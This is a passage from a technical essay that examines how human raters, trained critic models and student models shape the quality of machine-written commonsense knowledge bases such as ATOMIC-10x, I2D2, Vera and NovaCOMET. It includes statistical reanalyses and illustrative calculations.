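| GPT-3 Curie | 30 | 29 | 22 | 29 | 110 |
| GPT-J | 27 | 29 | 23 | 27 | 106 |
| T5-11B | 28 | 27 | 28 | 24 | 107 |

In the first column, GPT-3 leads the human-written entries by three triples. If both sources were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in four. A perfect score on 30 triples is compatible with a true rate as low as 88%, and 27 out of 30 with a true rate between about 74% and 98%.

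The counts are unstable. Raters accepted only 22 of the GPT-3 triples in the third group, but 29 of the next 30, which the critic had ranked lower.

Label noise probably explains part of why nearly one in ten of the best human-written entries were rated bad. Only one person rated each triple in this experiment. If that person makes a mistake 11% of the time, even a flawless set would have an accept rate of only 89%, which is about where the other three sources level off.

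Slips cannot be equally common on all triples, however. If raters rejected 11% of good triples regardless of how clear they were, it would be practically impossible for the main critic to achieve its average precision of 94.0 against single ratings. More likely, raters nearly always accept obviously good triples and are less consistent on the rest, so a critic that can recognise the obvious ones can exceed 89%. The small critics each had only 1,400 labels to learn from, and some of their top choices were probably borderline. The plateau may therefore reflect noisy labels and weak critics more than any limit on the quality of what people write.

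### When the panel also trains the critic

West and colleagues used the same form to collect ratings for training the critic and for evaluating its work. For both tasks, workers needed a qualification for high accuracy on earlier ratings of knowledge-base triples. Accuracy here must mean agreement with some set of approved answers. The requirement presumably kept out careless workers, but it may also have kept out careful ones with unusual opinions.

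Using one standard for training and testing is normal in machine learning, and it is how the critic learned what the team wanted. It also means the critic selects for whatever this kind of panel approves, including the panel's mistakes.

Suppose that 3% of GPT-3's unfiltered triples are false but sound right to most workers. The panel accepts them, so they are part of the 78.5%. A critic that learned from similar workers has no reason to treat them differently from true triples, of which it keeps 47% at the strictest cutoff. Since it keeps only 38% of all triples, the popular falsehoods become more common:

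3% × (0.47 / 0.38) = 3.7%

The panel would still report 96.4%, but 92.7% of the triples would be both accepted and true. True statements that sound wrong would instead become rarer. The critic keeps only 6% of the triples that the panel rejects, so if these statements made up 2% of the original, they would make up about 0.3% of the filtered version.

The 3% and 2% are invented, and the real numbers may be much smaller for everyday subjects. But as long as the critic has learned the panel's preferences, the effect will be in the same direction. Part of the 9.6-point lead over the unfiltered ATOMIC-2020 could therefore come from a closer match to the raters' beliefs rather than to the facts.

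Only mistakes that many workers share carry over in this way. If one worker misread a training triple and mislabelled it, three other workers would probably not make the same mistake on a different triple months later.

The panel's votes may also not be independent if its members don't answer for themselves. West and colleagues published their paper in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, so few of their workers can have asked a chatbot for answers. Workers on later panels could have done so. If 30% of workers relied on the same chatbot, at least two of the three raters would be relying on it for about 22% of triples, and its answers would effectively decide those votes. Researchers could not detect this from the agreement statistics, because kappa would probably rise when people copied from one model, since they would agree with each other more often than people who think separately.

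### Whose common sense the panel represents

Even a panel of careful, honest raters represents only some people. In *I2D2*, Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues (2022) collected general statements, such as "birds can fly", that a smaller language model wrote and a critic filtered. Their raters came from North America, and they acknowledge that the entries mostly represent what counts as true in English-speaking Western cultures, particularly in North America.

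Their agreement figure also doesn't measure how often the panel was unanimous. They reasonably avoid kappa, which is unreliable when nearly all labels are the same, and report that at least two of three raters chose the same label 92.5% of the time. Raters had four options: true, false, don't know and garbled. If raters had used only true and false, at least two of the three would have agreed every time. The figure mainly shows that three-way splits were rare, and it would be almost the same for a panel that often split two to one.

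In *NovaCOMET*, which presents a later commonsense model, West, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) write that existing tests tend to define truth from fixed perspectives, which makes it hard to tell whether a model reflects general human agreement or agreement within one part of the population. Their raters used nearly the same scale as those for ATOMIC-10x. On a sample of 200 entries with three ratings each, kappa was 0.32, lower than the 0.41 for ATOMIC-10x.

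*A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (Whiting and Watts, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on how much common sense people share. In the study, 2,046 Mechanical Turk workers each rated about 50 of 4,407 statements. According to Liu (2024), in a set of slides about the study titled *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, 697 of the statements came from ATOMIC, 581 from ConceptNet, and others from news articles, political emails and popular sayings.

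For each statement, workers said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would. Whiting and Watts calculated two scores from the answers. Consensus is 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the share of people who agree. It is 0 when opinion is evenly divided and 1 when everybody agrees or everybody disagrees. Awareness is the share of people who correctly predict the majority view. They call the overall score commonsensicality. It is the square root of the product of consensus and awareness, so a statement needs high values on both to score well.

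Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) give an example from the same data in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. Of 22 people who rated "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed and 21 thought that most others would. Consensus is 2 × (0.86 − 0.5) = 73%, awareness is 95%, and the overall score is 83%. Only 12 of 21 people agreed with the saying that eighty percent of success is showing up.

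Both statements would pass a majority vote, so the result would not show the difference between them. The same is true of ATOMIC-10x, where a triple that two of three raters accept has a consensus of only 33% on this formula but counts as much toward the accept rate as one that all three accept.

Whiting and Watts also measured how many beliefs people share as a group, by asking what fraction p of people give the same answers on a fraction q of the statements. Complete data would have required nine million ratings, so they trained a model on the 102,300 they had and used it to predict the rest. Liu reports that in a sample of 50 statements, about 8% of people shared a quarter of them and almost nobody shared half. According to the slides, these numbers are probably too high, because the predictions overestimated agreement.

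This is compatible with accept rates of 87% or 96% because the two measures require different kinds of agreement. A panel votes on one entry at a time, and different people can make up the majority each time, whereas a shared set of beliefs requires the same people to match on every statement in it. A quarter of 50 statements is 12 or 13. If each person had an independent 82% chance of matching the group on each of these, only about 8% of people would match on all of them. Matching was also harder than in a normal vote. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, a summary from the researchers' own laboratory, explains that each person's answer combined their own view with their guess about other people's.

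A knowledge base can consist almost entirely of entries that most people accept, even if no one person accepts all of them. The accept rate can still be correct, but "what people know" is then a composite of many people's judgments, and a program trained on millions of majority verdicts may learn a set of claims that nobody accepts in full.

It is less clear that a different panel would have voted differently. CSSLab reports that common sense varied little by race or political leaning and depended much more on the statement being judged. People agreed most on plain factual claims about the physical world. If that holds for triples, replacing one group of American workers with another might change few verdicts. But the statements were in English and the workers all came from Mechanical Turk, so the result is weak evidence about how people in other countries would vote.

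On the ATOMIC-10x form, a triple that is true for some people counts as accepted, which gives some protection to customs from elsewhere. But workers can apply this rule only to customs they have heard of. For other customs, the appropriate answer is "too unfamiliar to judge", which the critic learned to treat as a rejection. About 84 of the 3,000 unfiltered triples in the sample fell into the "no judgement" column, and only about 9 of them remained at the strictest cutoff. The critic removed nearly nine in ten of the triples the panel could not judge, compared with about half of those the panel accepted. Many of the triples it could not judge may have been obscure or badly written, but any accurate description of a practice unknown to the raters would have been at similar risk of removal.

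People may also be poor at judging what holds for others. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* describes an experiment on what people associate with words for animals and politicians. Participants predicted that about two thirds of the others would share their answer, almost regardless of how many did. Most thought they were in the majority even when practically nobody agreed. The experiment was about the meanings of words, so the result may not carry over directly to judgments about everyday events. If it does, a worker who marks a triple "farfetched" because it does not fit their own life will seldom suspect that others would disagree.

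### Where agreement makes an entry correct

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a triple is true or false whatever the panel thinks. Nguyen and colleagues challenge this, pointing out that social scientists treat common sense as beliefs that members of a community share, rather than as unquestionable truths. On this view, a person has common sense if their beliefs match those of their community. They also cite audits of commonsense tests in which new raters contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers. If no correct answer exists apart from what people think, a panel's approval is part of what makes an entry correct, and it makes little sense to object that the panel could be wrong.

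The argument is convincing for some of the seven relations in ATOMIC-10x. In one triple, X takes care of a monkey and, as a result, people see X as kind. The entry is correct if most people would see X as kind, regardless of any facts about monkeys or X's real motives. About 884,000 triples, or 14% of the unfiltered knowledge base, use this relation, which describes how others see X.

Another million or so describe how X feels, for instance that someone who is not well liked feels lonely. The panel has good evidence for judging these, because its members have feelings and have observed other people's. But the members could agree and still be wrong about how a situation feels if few of them have been in it.

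For most of the other relations, the argument is weak. X gets in shape after starting to run because of how bodies respond to exercise, and a community that believed otherwise would be mistaken. The same goes for what X needed to do beforehand and for what could prevent an event. Nguyen and colleagues' own data point to this difference, since people agreed more about facts than about opinions. Statements that raters classed as facts scored 9.4 points higher on average. People may agree about facts because they have all seen the same evidence, in which case the evidence, not the agreement, makes the entry correct.

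Agreement is not always enough even for claims about how people come across. Many people may see a homeless person as lazy. An entry that records this could accurately describe a prejudice, but a program that treats it as a fact about homeless people would learn something false and harmful. The form for ATOMIC-10x lets workers flag prejudice, but the flag does not affect the accept rate.

If community opinion is the standard, three people are a very small sample. When 90% of a community would accept an entry, a majority of three random members will accept it 97% of the time. When 60% would accept it, that falls to 65%, so the three contradict the community's majority about a third of the time. These errors partly cancel out in an average over a thousand triples, but not in the verdict on any single entry that a critic learns from or a user looks up.

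Nguyen and colleagues had about 23 ratings for each statement, but the resulting scores still had limited stability. When they randomly split the raters into two halves and scored every statement separately in each, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match. They interpret this as showing how much human common sense varies. Some of the mismatch must be sampling error, because each half had only about a dozen raters per statement, so the figure overstates the real variation.

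The ATOMIC-10x form is poorly suited to polling a community's beliefs, because workers judge whether a triple is at least sometimes true or true for some people. A worker who sees nothing kind in keeping a monkey should still accept that triple, since others might see it as kind. To find out what a community believes, researchers would have to ask workers for their own view of X and publish how the votes divided, not just whether the triple was accepted or rejected.

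## How trained critics perform on statements unlike their training data

The ATOMIC-10x critic scored 94.0 on triples from the same collection as its training data. It may have learned what is plausible in everyday life, or it may have learned the mistakes GPT-3 Curie typically makes when completing seven particular prompts. Either could produce a high score on Curie's triples, so distinguishing between them requires testing the critic on statements from other sources.

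Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *VERA*, tested the critic on 29 commonsense benchmarks, which are published sets of test questions. They turned each possible answer into a statement. For example, a question about what people use to cut paper might become "People use scissors to cut paper" and "People use a spoon to cut paper". The statement the critic scores highest counts as its answer. Four benchmarks instead contain single statements to mark true or false, and a score above 0.5 counts as "true".

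They also tested the I2D2 critic, which filters general statements rather than triples, and Vera, their own critic for commonsense statements of many kinds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmarks | Guessing | ATOMIC-10x critic | I2D2 critic | Vera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 that Vera had trained on | 34.5 | 36.6 | 55.0 | 85.5 |
| 5 new to Vera, with similar tasks | 36.8 | 38.3 | 54.8 | 81.7 |
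| 7 new to Vera, with less similar tasks | 39.3 | 43.4 | 67.1 | 83.4 |

The "guessing" column follows from the number of answers per question. The five benchmarks in the second row have two, two, eleven, four and two answers, so guessing would score:

(50 + 50 + 9.1 + 25 + 50) / 5 = 36.8%

The paper's appendix lists two other benchmarks, QuaRel and Story Cloze, as having four answers per question, but its statement counts show that they have two.

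The ATOMIC-10x critic beats guessing by only two to four points. It did about as well as random guessing on CommonsenseQA (20.2% with five answers per question) and QASC (12.4% with eight). A badly placed cutoff cannot explain this, because 25 of the 29 benchmarks are multiple-choice and depend only on which answer gets the highest score.

### How much the format explains

West and colleagues built the ATOMIC-10x critic to filter triples about people and events, but seven of the 17 benchmarks in the first row are science questions. The I2D2 critic is a useful comparison because it also started from RoBERTa-Large and learned from a similar number of human labels (12,000 against 8,000), but its labels were for plain statements, which look much more like the benchmarks. On ComVE, which asks for the sensible one of two short sentences, the I2D2 critic scored 88.3% and the ATOMIC-10x critic 52.6%.

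Multiple-choice questions also make some of the critic's strengths less useful. About half of its improvement over random scores on Curie's triples came from detecting faults in the event or the inference alone. All the answers to a multiple-choice question share the same event, so an odd event would lower all their scores. People wrote most of the wrong answers, so these are less likely to contain the awkward phrasing that helps the critic identify a bad triple.

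The format probably does not fully explain the critic's low scores. COPA asks which of two events is the likelier cause or effect of a third, which is close to what an if-then triple expresses, and its statements are about as long as the triples. The critic got 53.0% of 500 questions right, which is within the margin of error of the 50% expected from guessing. It scored 62.8% on Story Cloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, against 50% for guessing, and 39.2% on Social IQA, a test about social situations, against 33.3% for guessing. Both differences are too large to be luck. The critic seems to have learned a little general knowledge about how events follow one another.

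The critic's results on ATOMIC-10x still hold, because people rated the filtered triples directly, and a critic can remove Curie's mistakes even if it can't pass a science exam. Its narrowness matters when a builder reuses it on text from a different generator. Suppose the new generator is right 95% of the time and the critic's scores are no better than random on its output. A cutoff that keeps 38% of the triples would then pass correct and incorrect triples at the same rate, so it would discard 62% of the triples and leave the accept rate at 95%. The builder would need new human ratings to discover this.

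West and colleagues trained a separate critic on new labels for each of the four knowledge sources, so their experiment doesn't settle whether a critic trained on one source works on another.

### How Vera learned from many sources

Liu and colleagues tried to avoid this narrowness by training Vera on about seven million statements from 21 sources. They built Vera from the part of Google's T5 language model that reads text. This part has about five billion parameters, about 14 times as many as either of the two older critics.

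The first stage of training used about six million statements from ATOMIC-2020 and GenericsKB, a collection of general claims. These sources contain mostly true statements, so the team made three false versions of each entry by replacing its subject with random subjects from the same source. This might turn "birds can fly" into "bricks can fly", but it might also produce "bats can fly", a true statement labeled "false". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such errors occur and that most of the false statements are easy to spot.

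The second stage used about 400,000 cleaner statements from 19 labelled datasets. Seventeen are the question sets in the first row of the table. The other two are human ratings of machine-written statements from the ATOMIC-10x and I2D2 projects, so Vera's training data included essentially the same 8,000 ratings used to train the ATOMIC-10x critic.

A critic might learn question writers' habits instead of what is true. To reduce this risk, the Vera team had a small language model write 50 answers to each question in nine of the datasets. They kept the three answers with the lowest probabilities, provided each was below 15%, and labelled them false. West and colleagues had found that GPT-3's probabilities filtered triples poorly, but this task is easier because only the least likely of the 50 answers need to be wrong. The added falsehoods helped most on benchmarks that were new to Vera and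 slightly lowered its scores on the others.

Vera gives each statement a number z, which can be positive or negative, and converts it to a score s between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the model to reduce a total penalty, or loss, with three parts:

L = L_binary + L_multiclass + 0.1 × L_contrastive

The binary loss is computed separately for each statement. For a statement with score s, it is −log(s) if the statement is true and −log(1 − s) if it is false. A true statement that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one that scores 0.1 adds 2.30.

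The multiclass loss compares the answers to one question. It is the negative log of the fraction you get by dividing e^z for the correct answer by the sum of e^z over all the answers, where z is the score Vera gives an answer. The loss is small only if the correct answer scores well above the rest. This teaches Vera to separate statements that differ by a word or two.

The contrastive loss pulls statements with the same label together in Vera's internal representations and pushes true and false ones apart. Removing it hurt performance most on the new benchmarks, which suggests that it helps the model generalise.

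Vera was overconfident after training, so Liu and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw output z by a constant T before converting it to a score. If z is 3, the score is 95%, but a T of 2 lowers it to 82%. Scaling keeps the statements in the same order but makes each score a better estimate of how often statements with that score are true. The team chose the T that minimised the average gap between the scores and the actual share of true statements on validation data. The gap was at most 3 points for each group of benchmarks but reached 8 on machine-written statements. A statement that scores just above a cutoff of 0.9 may therefore not have a 90% chance of being true.

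### Sorting machine-written statements

Benchmark questions only approximate a critic's actual task, so Liu and colleagues also tested the models on statements that language models had written and people had rated. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good statement scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, which is 50% for random guessing.

Vera had a higher AUROC than all the other models on the ATOMIC-10x triples and on the I2D2 statements, where it beat I2D2's own critic by two points. But Vera had trained on other ratings from both projects, so neither result shows how it would perform on statements from an unfamiliar generator.

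The third set of statements came from Rainier, a model that writes background knowledge for answering questions. Rainier was the only generator in the test whose output Vera had not trained on. Despite its specialised training, Vera did only about as well on this set as the best alternatives, which included Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5, two general language models that the team simply asked whether each statement was correct.

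A smaller test used 27 commonsense mistakes that people had reported ChatGPT making, each paired with a corrected version. Vera caught 20 of the mistakes (74%) and wrongly flagged two of the corrected versions, so 91% of the statements it flagged were in fact mistakes. By the measures used for ATOMIC-10x, it let through 93% of the correct statements and 26% of the incorrect ones. With only 27 mistakes, the share it catches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 87%, and errors that people post online are probably not typical.

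Vera gave the false statement "70 is a smaller number than 58" a score of 0.14. But it gave 0.80 to the false claim that one can draw a diagonal in a triangle and 0.86 to the false claim that a lunar eclipse can follow a solar eclipse the next day. The corrected versions replace "possible" with "impossible", and Vera scored both below 0.5. Liu and colleagues warn that rewording and negation can cause Vera to misjudge statements, which may explain these errors.

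### NovaCOMET's critic

The critic in *NovaCOMET* transfers broadly without having been trained on millions of statements. West and colleagues trained it on 20,000 human labels, with one rater per entry. Of these labels, 16,000 were for entries written by newer OpenAI models, and 2,000 each were for entries from ATOMIC-10x and ATOMIC-2020. The entries use questions in ordinary language, such as "What will happen next?", instead of the seven fixed relations. Raters scored each entry from 0 (invalid) to 3 (always or often true), and the critic's plausibility score is the probability it assigns to a 2 or a 3.

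The raters agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.32), but the critic still did well on benchmarks, as this comparison shows for the seven that both papers used.

| Benchmark | Guessing | ATOMIC-10x critic | I2D2 critic | NovaCOMET critic | Vera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 30.5 | 53.3 | 74.4 | 85.9 |
| αNLI | 50.0 | 51.0 | 71.1 | 80.4 | 83.9 |
| CODAH | 25.0 | 29.4 | 67.3 | 86.7 | 88.6 |
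| Winogrande | 50.0 | 50.3 | 55.6 | 79.6 | 92.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.0 | 20.2 | 61.5 | 76.7 | 78.0 |
| Social IQA | 33.3 | 39.2 | 56.5 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
| Physical IQA | 50.0 | 53.9 | 67.4 | 83.4 | 88.5 |

It also scored 80.3% on CosmosQA and 58.6% on RiddleSense, a set of riddles.

Vera had trained on questions from the last four benchmarks in the table. On the first three, which were new to both models, Vera averaged 86.1% and the NovaCOMET critic averaged 80.5%, despite training on a tiny fraction as many statements.

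This critic differs from the ATOMIC-10x critic in several ways, so the table can't show which of them made it more general. It had more labels and more varied entries, and it started from a version of T5 with about 11 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as RoBERTa-Large. The size of the starting model probably matters a lot, since Liu and colleagues found that performance rose steadily with size across versions of Vera. Twenty thousand ratings of everyday situations also cannot contain most of the facts needed to answer questions about physics or riddles. The critic must have learned much of that knowledge in its original training on text, while the ratings taught it what raters accept. If so, it will also have learned errors from that text.

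### Text from newer generators

Critics have continued to improve on the older benchmarks. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a similar model to notice when a single important word changes, in *Counterfactual Samples Constructing and Training for Commonsense Statements Estimation*. They report an average of 87.5% on nine benchmarks, compared with 84.4% for Vera. Two of the nine scores differ between the paper's tables, but the average is above 87% either way.

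Their paper also illustrates how a critic can judge a statement correctly while relying on irrelevant words. Given a sentence about Mr. July ordering wires for dinner at a Chinese restaurant, a model trained without their method relied heavily on "Mr. July" and "at". A model trained with it relied more on words such as "dinner" and "restaurant". This is only one example, but a critic that depends on irrelevant words could fail when a new generator phrases things differently. The paper's filtering experiment does not test this, because it used text from the original GPT-3.

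*CANDLE* (2024) provides more direct evidence that Vera can filter a new collection. In its pipeline, language models write new concrete events to fit abstract ones, and Vera is used to discard bad results. A cutoff of 0.9 reduced the number of triples from 6.18 million to 2.21 million and raised the accept rate from 77.9% to 94.5%. By the same calculation as for ATOMIC-10x, Vera kept about 43% of the good triples and 9% of the bad ones.

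These rates are close to the ATOMIC-10x critic's 47% and 6% at its strictest cutoff, even though the builders used Vera as published, without collecting ratings of their own output to train it. The task was partly familiar, since Vera's training data included hundreds of thousands of human-written if-then triples. Still, the result suggests that a broadly trained critic can replace a custom one with a moderate loss of precision.

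The comparison between Vera and general language models has held up less well. Liu and colleagues reported that Vera beat GPT-4 in all three groups of benchmarks, but warned that their method may have underestimated GPT-4. OpenAI's interface gave them only a "yes" or "no" for each statement, so when GPT-4 output "yes" for two answers to the same question, they picked one at random.

Such ties cannot occur on the four true-or-false benchmarks, and GPT-4 beat Vera on all of them, averaging 85.5% to Vera's 78.1%. GPT-4's scores are all whole percentages, which suggests it was tested on about 100 questions per benchmark. Even with samples that small, the difference in averages is unlikely to be luck. Vera's lead over general models was therefore doubtful even in 2023. *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (2025) still used Vera for comparison, alongside GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

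*STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) tested prompted language models, rather than trained critics, on text from recent models. Six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote sets of four sentences that differ only in who performs an action. In one set, the person who catches a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field is a goalie (clearly plausible), a referee (somewhat plausible), a hockey player (somewhat implausible) or a ballerina (clearly implausible).

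Eight psycholinguistics students rated 120 of the sentences. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. But even the best model judged only 57% of the somewhat implausible events correctly. That figure is rough because the sample contained just 30 such events. The students disagreed most about events near the line between plausible and implausible.

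The rating form for ATOMIC-10x would probably not have separated the referee from the hockey player, since a rater could reasonably say that either event happens sometimes. Those ratings would therefore give a critic little training signal for the difference. If newer generators make fewer blatant mistakes, a larger share of the remaining errors will be borderline cases like this. Critics trained on older text will have seen fewer examples of them, and new human ratings will be less consistent.

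## Training a model on what a critic approves

ATOMIC-10x has inferences for 165,000 events, but a program may need one for an event that isn't on the list. West and colleagues therefore also trained GPT-2 XL on the knowledge base, so that this smaller model could complete a triple for any event. Researchers call the smaller model a student and the model that wrote its training data a teacher.

The team trained student models on three versions of ATOMIC-10x and compared them with one trained on the human-written ATOMIC-2020. Each model generated inferences for 1,000 event-relation pairs held out from ATOMIC-2020, and people rated the inferences the same way as before.

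| Model | Accept rate of training data | Accept rate of model's inferences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL without this training | | 45.1% |
| GPT-3 | | 73.3% |
| Student of unfiltered ATOMIC-10x | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| Student of ATOMIC-2020 (human) | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| Student of lightly filtered ATOMIC-10x | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| Student of strictly filtered ATOMIC-10x | 96.4% | 87.5% |

With 1,000 ratings per model, the margin of error for the difference between two models is about 3.5 points. The strictly filtered student is clearly better than the one trained on human writing, but the lightly filtered student's lead of 1.4 points could be due to chance.

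Strict filtering helped even though it removed 62% of the training data. It raised the data's accept rate by 17.9 points and the student's by 9.1, about half as much. Some of this gain may reflect the raters' tastes, since the critic learned from similar raters who used the same form.

### How a student can beat its teacher

The unfiltered student beat GPT-3 by five points, although GPT-3 wrote everything in its training set. West and colleagues suggest that writing knowledge down and training GPT-2 on it may have filtered out some of GPT-3's mistakes, and that the student may benefit from specialising in one kind of commonsense knowledge. They leave both ideas for future work.

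A student model trained on GPT-3's output could avoid learning its scattered mistakes. Suppose GPT-3 usually writes that X needed shoes or a free hour before going for a run, but occasionally adds something absurd, different each time. The training data would then include shoes and free time with many similar events and each absurdity only once, so the student would learn the sensible answers much more strongly. The student would still learn a mistake that GPT-3 makes consistently, because it would look like any other pattern.

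The paper describes the student as 100 times smaller than its teacher, but that figure compares it with Davinci, which generated only the events. Curie, a smaller model than Davinci, generated the inferences, which is the task the student was trained to do.

The table also has no row for GPT-3 combined with the critic, a pairing that would probably have been the strongest competitor. West and colleagues left it out because the critic may reject every inference for some events, leaving no answer to rate. A student model always produces an answer, which makes it more convenient, but it does so even when it should not.

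### I2D2's loop

In ATOMIC-10x, knowledge passes once from a large model to a small one. Bhagavatula and colleagues wanted to know whether a small model could improve by training on the best of its own output. Their system, I2D2, writes its general statements in a repeating loop:

1. A program turns about 39,000 everyday concepts and goals into 1.6 million openings, such as "A bicycle has". GPT-3 helped to extend the list of concepts but did not write any of the statements.
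2. GPT-2 XL completes each opening ten times, which gives about 16 million statements. A search method called NeuroLogic Decoding steers it towards short, general claims.
3. A critic trained on about 12,000 human labels scores the statements, and the program discards those below a cutoff.
4. The team fine-tunes GPT-2 XL on the remaining statements, which makes it more likely to write similar ones, and goes back to step 2.

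NeuroLogic Decoding looks for the completion y of an opening x that maximises:

P(y|x) − λ × (number of broken rules)

P(y|x) is the probability that GPT-2 XL assigns to the completion, and λ sets the penalty for breaking a rule. The rules allow at most one function word, such as "in" or "of", and no connecting words, such as "although". Without these rules, GPT-2 XL tends to generate rambling text or stories.

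People rated the statements before the critic removed any, so the ratings measure changes in GPT-2 XL itself. They judged 45% of the statements valid at first, 58% after one round of fine-tuning and 62% after two. If each percentage is based on the full test sample of about 1,200 statements, the margin of error for a difference is about four points. The 13-point gain from the first round is well above that margin, but the four-point gain from the second is about equal to it. Bhagavatula and colleagues stopped after two rounds because they lacked computing resources, and they expected later gains to shrink.

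Raters judged over 90% of a sample of 1,000 filtered statements valid. They accepted 76% of a sample from GenericsKB, which an earlier team had extracted from text. Most of I2D2's advantage comes from the critic. Filtering raised the share of valid statements from 62% to 90%, which multiplies the odds that a statement is valid by about 5.5. If the critic had improved the odds equally for GPT-2 XL's original output, the valid share would have risen from 45% to 82%, so two rounds of fine-tuning added about eight points to the final figure.

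The comparison with GPT-3 has the same problem. Without a critic, 82% of the statements written by an instruction-trained GPT-3 were valid, a far higher share than for GPT-2 XL without one. By the same odds calculation, I2D2's critic could have raised GPT-3's share to about 96%. The result still shows that a weak model with a good filter can match a strong one without a filter, which is useful to a builder who cannot afford the strong one.

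Bhagavatula and colleagues use human ratings to assess the validity of I2D2's statements, but they use a model to assess harm. They estimate that about 1.3% of the statements may be morally unacceptable, based on Delphi, a model trained to predict people's moral judgements, so the estimate is only as reliable as Delphi. They explain that these cases include inaccurate or unverifiable statements as well as toxic ones. The 1.3% can't cover everything wrong with the collection, however, because human raters declined to call up to 10% of the filtered statements valid.

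### Little measurable gain from a stronger generator

For NovaCOMET, a later project, West and colleagues started with better material. An early ChatGPT model wrote the inferences, and the critic gave over half of the 2.18 million entries a score of at least 0.99. The team trained one version of an 11-billion-parameter model on all the entries and another on only those that scored at least 0.99.

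People rated both versions on 100 items in each of four tests: filling the gap in a story, drawing inferences from a conversation, explaining events and completing triples. The scores run from 0 to 1. The last column shows the largest possible margin of error for the change.

| Test | All entries | Filtered at 0.99 | Change | Maximum margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story gaps (αNLG) | 0.814 | 0.827 | +0.013 | ±0.106 |
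| Conversations (Reflect) | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.000 | ±0.095 |
| Explanations (TellMeWhy) | 0.928 | 0.916 | −0.012 | ±0.074 |
| Triples (ATOMIC-2020) | 0.847 | 0.848 | +0.001 | ±0.100 |

When ratings lie between 0 and 1 and average m, their variance cannot exceed m(1 − m). The maximum margin for the story test is therefore:

1.96 × √((0.814 × 0.186 + 0.827 × 0.173) / 100) = 0.106

The real margins are smaller because some ratings fall between the extremes, but even margins half this size would be several times as large as the changes. With 100 items, moving a single answer from the lowest rating to the highest changes the average by 0.01. The biggest improvement in the table is little more than that, and the four changes average almost zero.

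West and colleagues conclude that using plausibility scores generally improves the model. They also kept all the entries and attached the critic's score to each, so that users could ask the trained model for plausible answers. This raised two of the four scores and lowered the other two, by at most 0.027, which is also well within the margins.

The data don't rule out a benefit from filtering. If 90% of NovaCOMET's unfiltered entries were already good, perfect filtering could raise that share by ten points and, at the rate seen with ATOMIC-10x, improve the student model's score by about five. A test with 100 items could easily miss that gain. To detect a real improvement of 0.013, the team would have needed roughly 2,800 items per model, assuming a typical spread in the ratings.

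### How much error a filter can absorb

Training on machine-written data can also make a model worse, a problem known as model collapse. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated when an imperfect filter prevents this. They considered a generator that attaches one of two labels to each example and is wrong with probability p. In terms of the true-pass rate t and the false-pass rate f, training succeeds if:

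p < t / (t + f)

After filtering, the remaining correct labels amount to (1 − p) × t of the original data and the remaining wrong ones to p × f. The condition is that the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones. When this holds, a simple classifier with unlimited data learns the right rule perfectly. Above the threshold, where wrong labels outnumber correct ones, it learns the exact opposite rule.

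The ATOMIC-10x critic's strictest cutoff has a threshold of about 88%, so by this standard it could make a generator usable even if most of its output is wrong. But a student model that writes text imitates the mixture it was trained on rather than choosing the majority answer for each fact, so it will still write some errors even if correct entries greatly outnumber incorrect ones.

The threshold is also an average over all subjects. Suppose the critic does well overall but, on one subject, accepts false statements as often as true ones. On that subject t equals f, and the threshold is 50%, the same as without a filter. If the generator is wrong more often than right on that subject, the student will mostly learn falsehoods.

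Feng and colleagues also found that a model that writes better is not always better at selecting training data. They had Llama-2, a language model from Meta, write news summaries, and then trained new copies of it on selected summaries. When they selected the summaries to which Llama-2 itself gave the highest probability, the resulting model was better than the original. Selecting with the newer Llama-3 worked about as well as choosing at random, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries. A builder therefore has to measure t and f on the generator's own output and can't infer them from the critic's general ability.

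### What repeated rounds do to errors

Repeatedly training a model on what a critic approves gives the critic's mistakes more chances to spread. Bhagavatula and colleagues contrast I2D2 with an earlier system that learned to write programs and used a compiler as its filter. They say a compiler is right by definition, whereas their critic can be wrong.

In an example with invented numbers, a generator's statements are 60% true, 35% obviously false and 5% false in a way that the critic favors. The critic passes 50% of the true statements, 5% of the obvious falsehoods and 60% of the falsehoods it favors. After each round, the generator trains on the approved statements and produces new ones in the same proportions, while the critic stays the same.

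| Rounds of training | True | Obviously false | Appealing but false | Share the critic passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 35% |
| 1 | 86% | 5% | 9% | 49% |
| 2 | 89% | 1% | 11% | 51% |
| 3 | 87% | 0% | 13% | 51% |
| 5 | 83% | 0% | 17% | 52% |
| 10 | 66% | 0% | 34% | 53% |

The first two rounds improve the generator a great deal because they remove the obvious falsehoods. After that, the ratio of appealing falsehoods to true statements grows by a fifth each round. The share of statements that the critic passes rises throughout, so a builder who watched only this number would think the loop was still working.

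The long-run outcome depends on how often the critic passes each kind of falsehood compared with true statements. If it passed 40% of the appealing falsehoods instead of 60%, those falsehoods would gradually disappear. At 50%, the share of true statements would level off at 92%. A critic that passes any one kind of falsehood more often than true statements can therefore ruin a generator over many rounds, even if its average values of t and f are excellent.

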